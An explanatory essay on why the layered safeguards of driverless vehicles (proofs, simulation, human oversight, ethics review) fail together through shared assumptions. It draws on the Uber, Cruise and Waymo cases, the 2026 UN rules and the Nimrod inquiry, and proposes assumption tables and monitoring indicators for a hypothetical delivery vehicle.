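Investigators mostly study cases where the layers failed. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. An investigation of one trip can't establish how often operators caught mistakes on the others, or how often they looked at their phones and nothing happened. Teoh and colleagues warn that the Uber and Cruise crashes may not be typical of driverless cars, even though they were enough to end both companies' programmes. The investigation reports also contain very little about proofs or ethics panels, so they are mainly evidence about software and people.

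Knowing the outcome makes the mistake look obvious. Cruise employees described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical", while Koopman, who had a timeline that worked backwards from the crash, thought the warning signs were clear. Corrections made afterwards also benefit from hindsight. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, but its engineers already knew what the software had to detect. A fairer test would use crossings the engineers had never seen.

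Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by giving reviewers the safety documents written before an accident, mixed with documents for similar systems that had no accident. If reviewers named the fatal assumption only after learning what happened, it was harder to find than it seems from the accident report. If they named it without knowing about the accident, but also named dozens of assumptions that never caused harm, a company would still have to decide which ones to test.

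For each case, the table lists the assumption that best explains why several protections failed together. Investigators rarely describe their findings in terms of such assumptions, and another reader might choose a different one.

| Event | Shared assumption | Layers affected | Evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | The operator is watching the road | Emergency response of the driving software; factory braking; human oversight | Measurements of where operators looked on ordinary shifts |
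| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots will quickly recognise and correct a false nose-down command | MCAS safety assessment; simulator tests; pilots | Simulator sessions with a failed sensor and every alert it causes |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | The software knows what the car has hit and where that person is | Choice of response after a crash; remote assistance | Track tests in which a dummy ends up under the car |
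| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Only a few cars will need help at the same time | The cars' requests for confirmation; remote staff | A drill with hundreds of simultaneous requests and a damaged phone network |
| Waymo freeway closures, 2026 | The car recognises a closed lane | Driving software; remote assistance | Staged closures with other hazards nearby, and a count of entries per closure met |

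## What regulators require and what reviewers find

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had driven into closed lanes. A regulator approving a new vehicle has no such operating record, so it must look for weaknesses in the maker's documents and tests. The UN rules of June 2026 make the safety case the most important of those documents.

### Two treaties, one set of requirements

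The UN forum wrote its requirements into two legal instruments because its members belong to two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how the two instruments differ. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. An authority must approve each vehicle type, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law.

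More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the first vote, and all that did voted in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States and China, voted for the GTR. Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. It will not take effect if more than a fifth of them do.

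### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, says this includes regular independent audits, both internal and external. These audits examine how the company works, so an auditor could confirm that the delivery company has a procedure for testing brakes and that its staff followed it, without noticing that they tested on a dry day.

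The safety case has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the text put to the vote, explains that the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. Regulators can ask for demonstrations or further tests if they doubt a claim. Sidley points out that the draft sets no numerical performance limits. For example, the draft says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

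Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible. Amendments tabled two weeks before the vote, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, require them to document each simulation toolchain's purpose and limits. The delivery company would have to write down that its tyre model rests on a dry-track measurement, and an official who read this might ask for a wet test. But the company could list this limitation only if it had recognised it. The same amendments call for an explanation of how the vehicle responds to failures, including through redundant or diverse systems. This covers common causes of failure among the vehicle's parts, but not common causes of error among the pieces of evidence.

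Once the vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer must monitor it, investigate safety problems and report them. Under the amendments, the vehicle's data recorder must keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, those images would have started before Uber's software first detected Elaine Herzberg.

The draft says that after a collision a vehicle should remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move. Under this rule, Cruise's car in San Francisco would not have pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objects that in many places help may take a long time to arrive. Koopman's proposal that a car should need permission from remote staff before it moves would meet part of that objection.

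### Which layers the rules cover

The UN rules are strongest on simulation. They do not require a mathematical proof, although a manufacturer may include one in its safety case. They also do not yet settle how to treat a vehicle in which one neural network does all the driving. In October 2026, Japan proposed that regulators first list the problems such systems raise and then consider special requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

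The rules on human oversight deal mainly with the person in the car. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two types of feature. One relies on a "fallback user" who must drive when asked. The vehicle must check that the user is ready before it hands over control, and if the user does not respond, it must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. The other type works without a fallback user. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first version of the rules does not address remote assistance. A British paper from October 2026 suggests possible requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support fails to arrive, a problem Waymo's cars faced during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

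The table compares the UN rules with three other approaches.

| | Legal force | Proof | Simulation | Human oversight | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Binding where countries apply Regulation 185 | Optional | Required, with evidence that the simulator is credible | Fallback user covered; remote assistance left for later | No panel required |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Optional | Accepted as evidence, if justified | The safety case must cover people's roles | Sets no ethical values |
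| Britain's draft principles | Will guide a minister's decisions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No disproportionate rise in risk for any group |
| US federal government | Guidance only | Not among the planned topics | Planned guidance on testing | Planned guidance on remote assistance | Not among the planned topics |

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products that the American standards company UL first published in 2020. Like the UN rules, it requires a safety case and sets no pass mark. It does more to help authors avoid omissions, with long lists of hazards, faults and conditions that they must either address or justify leaving out. A list that mentioned slippery debris on the road could have prevented the delivery company's mistake. The standard also requires an independent assessment, and indicators that test the safety case's claims while the product is in service.

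Britain's government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The National Law Review lists them. One is that vehicles should adapt to road and weather conditions, which would apply directly to wet leaves. Another is that a vehicle should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. This is the clearest ethical requirement in the four approaches, and it would give a minister grounds to refuse a vehicle that often fails to detect wheelchair users.

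The draft also says that the human drivers a vehicle has to match should be sober, attentive British drivers who obey the traffic rules. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, the reduction relative to them would be 64%. The UN guidance is looser. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed passage that lets manufacturers explain how they have applied the idea of a competent and careful driver, with no method presumed better than another.

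The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and driving through work zones (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Meanwhile, states can act on their own, as California did.

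### Who decides what is enough

The Alliance supported the GTR's adoption but wants changes before the United States uses it. It says that nobody can yet measure "competent and careful". It also complains that the rules on simulators even cover the qualifications of individual staff but don't specify how much validation is sufficient. In its view, an outside reviewer only adds another subjective opinion.

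The Alliance's members would bear the costs, but the complaint has some merit because two assessors could read the same safety case and disagree. A precise test, however, can leave out hazards. If the law required vehicles to stop within ten metres from 30 km/h on dry asphalt, the delivery vehicle would pass, and the company would have no legal reason to consider leaves on the road. Regulators could use fixed tests for well-understood hazards and a safety case for the rest.

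A British paper from September 2026 found that the UN text also contains requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. A guidance document should help with interpretation, but the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Until then, much depends on whether the officials who read a safety case can spot a bad argument.

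### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet in the preceding years, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

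He found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading the company's reports.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence of safety, but it is a poor guide to the risk from a rare combination of a fuel leak and a hot pipe, or from an ageing aircraft. The outside adviser, from a separate company with its own staff, could have pointed this out, but that independence doesn't help if the staff don't read the documents. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter, involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

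### Fallacies, and whether safety cases work

The Nimrod safety case was unusually bad, but more careful ones also contain bad reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports fallacies in published safety cases, including ones for air traffic control and nuclear waste storage. It gives authors and reviewers a list of fallacies that includes arguing in a circle, relying on an unrepresentative sample, and ignoring evidence against the claim. An argument that contains a fallacy fails to show that the system is safe, though the system may still be safe.

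A reviewer with this list might ask whether one dry day is a representative sample of braking conditions, but only if she saw the test report. A search for fallacies in the proof would find nothing, because the braking figure is only a premise.

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases and set out the evidence for and against each. The supporting evidence came largely from practitioners' experience. Comparing accident rates would be difficult, because serious accidents are rare and a company that writes a thorough safety case is probably careful in other ways too.

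### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, thinks that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what people already believe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

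Trying to prove a safety claim leads to different tests than trying to disprove it. An engineer asked to show that a delivery vehicle can stop within ten metres may book the test track for a convenient afternoon. If she is asked to show that it can't, she will look for ice, worn brake pads, a full load of parcels and the street with the most trees.

One reply is that every approval rests on an argument, even if it is unwritten, like the one Adler and Klaes found behind older safety standards. This is a good reason to write the argument down, but it doesn't show that doing so makes people less biased.

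Bloomfield and Rushby reply more directly by making the search for defeaters part of the author's job. Psychologists have some evidence that this kind of instruction helps. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had students judge studies of the death penalty. Asking the students whether they would have reached the same judgement if the results had pointed the other way reduced their bias more than asking them to be fair. But the students had no commercial stake in their judgements, and an engineer whose launch date depends on the safety case can list doubts that are easy to answer. Leveson's criticism therefore still applies wherever the same people choose the doubts and decide when they have answered them.

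### Help from AI and from auditors

AI can raise doubts about a safety case, known as defeaters, without being under pressure to meet a launch date. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked language models to find defeaters in assurance cases for two systems, the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider and a small drone. The models found defeaters that experts had already identified, along with some plausible new ones. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar and colleagues sorted defeaters into types, which could help both people and language models look for them.

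These results show that AI can suggest useful doubts, but not how many serious ones it misses. They probably understate what AI can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since. Engineers still have to sort the useful doubts from the rest. If a model suggests 200 and ten matter, they have to read 20 for each useful one, and they may start to skim. If a model also wrote the safety case, an AI reviewer may share its blind spots.

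Outside auditors have begun to examine vehicle operators as well. Waymo, for example, has had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote-assistance programme. In such an audit, auditors can check whether staff have suitable training and whether the company follows its own procedures. They would also have to test the assistants on cases with known answers to learn how often an assistant gives a car wrong information, as happened with a school bus.

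### Searching for shared assumptions

A reviewer who reads the four layers separately can approve each one and still miss the assumption that connects them. Several methods can help her examine the layers together.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, organise a whole safety case around defeaters. A defeater can attack the claim, the evidence or the step between them. For the delivery vehicle's brakes, these might be:

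- The vehicle took 14 metres to stop on wet leaves, so the claim is false.
- The instrument on the test track was faulty, so the evidence is worthless.
- The test vehicle was empty, so a good result doesn't show that a loaded one stops as quickly.

Confidence grows as engineers eliminate defeaters. But the share eliminated can be misleading, because a team that identifies three defeaters and eliminates them all looks better than one that identifies 30 and eliminates 28. Engineers also have to report each defeater to the people responsible for every layer it affects, including the ethics panel.

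Dependent-failure analysis starts with pairs of things that are supposed to fail independently. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, applies it to components. Engineers check whether two components share a power supply, an input, an environment or a design process, and then either remove the connection or justify it. A company can check its safety evidence in the same way, by asking whether the proof and the simulator rely on the same measurement, or on measurements supplied by the same person or taken in the same weather.

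Engineers can check their assumptions about hardware against past failures. Nuclear operators in several countries pool their records of common-cause failures through a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Makers of driverless vehicles publish no comparable record of assumptions that turned out to be false, so their reviewers have to rely more on imagination.

Adler and Klaes describe a way to detect some mismatches automatically. Each component has its own assurance case, which states what the component guarantees and what it requires from others. For example, the brake supplier might guarantee a deceleration of 7 m/s² on dry asphalt, while the stopping proof requires 7 m/s² in light rain. Software can flag the mismatch, but only if the supplier specified that the guarantee applies to dry asphalt.

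A company can also have two teams list the assumptions separately, then use the overlap to estimate how many both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's assumptions. If it also found half of all the assumptions, there are 30 in total (20 × 15 / 10). The teams have found 25 of them, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults their inspections missed.

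The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious assumptions, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Separately written programs fail together for the same reason. Two teams of software engineers might agree on nearly everything and both forget the leaves, so one team should include people with different knowledge, such as a street cleaner or a driver who has worked in the district through a winter.

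### An assumption table for the delivery vehicle

The company can put the results in a table with one row for each assumption and one column for each layer. Each cell lists the evidence that the layer relies on.

| Assumption | Proof | Simulation | Human oversight | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² | Dry track test | Dry track test | Dry track test | Dry track test |
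| The brakes act within half a second | Supplier's figure | Supplier's figure | Supplier's figure | Supplier's figure |
| The sensors report a person ten metres ahead | None; taken as given | Simulated camera images | Simulated camera images, for alerts | Simulated camera images |
| Pedestrians resemble those in the street video | Affected through the sensors | August video | August video | August video |
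| Video reaches the supervisor in 0.15 seconds | Not used | Not used | Waymo's published delay | Waymo's published delay |

Layers with the same entry in a row share an assumption, even where their own documents word it differently. A layer marked "Not used" does not rely on that assumption, so it can still work if the assumption is false.

The top row is the most urgent. Engineers should measure braking on wet leaves in several of the district's streets and use the lowest figure in the proof. If that figure is 3.5 m/s², the vehicle can stop within ten metres only if it is travelling at about 24 km/h or less. The simulator should use separate measurements from other days. To test human oversight, a supervisor could stop the real vehicle on a wet road while someone measures the whole stopping distance. This would also check the supplier's half-second figure and the video delay, which the company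 took from Waymo and never measured on its own network. The panel needs to know the conditions of the others' tests and the worst result, but it doesn't need to run a braking test of its own.

The company could test the sensors on a track with child-sized dummies, but its evidence about pedestrians needs to come from video filmed during term. Collecting new evidence for every cell of the table would be wasteful. For example, a fourth measurement on dry asphalt would make the table look more varied without providing any evidence about leaves.

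The table contains only assumptions that somebody has noticed, so the company also needs a way to learn from what happens on the road. A British proposal, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, would have manufacturers specify in the safety case what they must monitor to check its arguments. The delivery company could give each row an indicator, such as the deceleration in every hard stop.

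Some evidence supports the use of indicators. The European Commission tested several on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An indicator can therefore detect danger on the road, but the test did not address whether it would help a company find the false assumption behind the danger.

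Indicators can also be slow. Suppose 2% of the vehicle's hard stops happen on wet leaves. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one such stop, the company needs 149 hard stops, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. If one trip in 500 includes a hard stop, that takes about 74,500 trips. A fleet of 100 vehicles making 20 trips a day each would need 37 days, and a single vehicle about ten years. Leaves fall in autumn, so a fleet that started work in March would probably record nothing unusual until October, however many trips it made.

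The company could speed this up by having one empty vehicle brake hard on a closed street every wet morning. It should also decide in advance how to respond to a bad reading. It could investigate any reading under 7 m/s² and slow the whole fleet that day if one falls under 6, which is too low for the ten-metre claim. The engineers would then go along the top row of the table and tell everyone who had relied on the dry track test, including the ethics panel.
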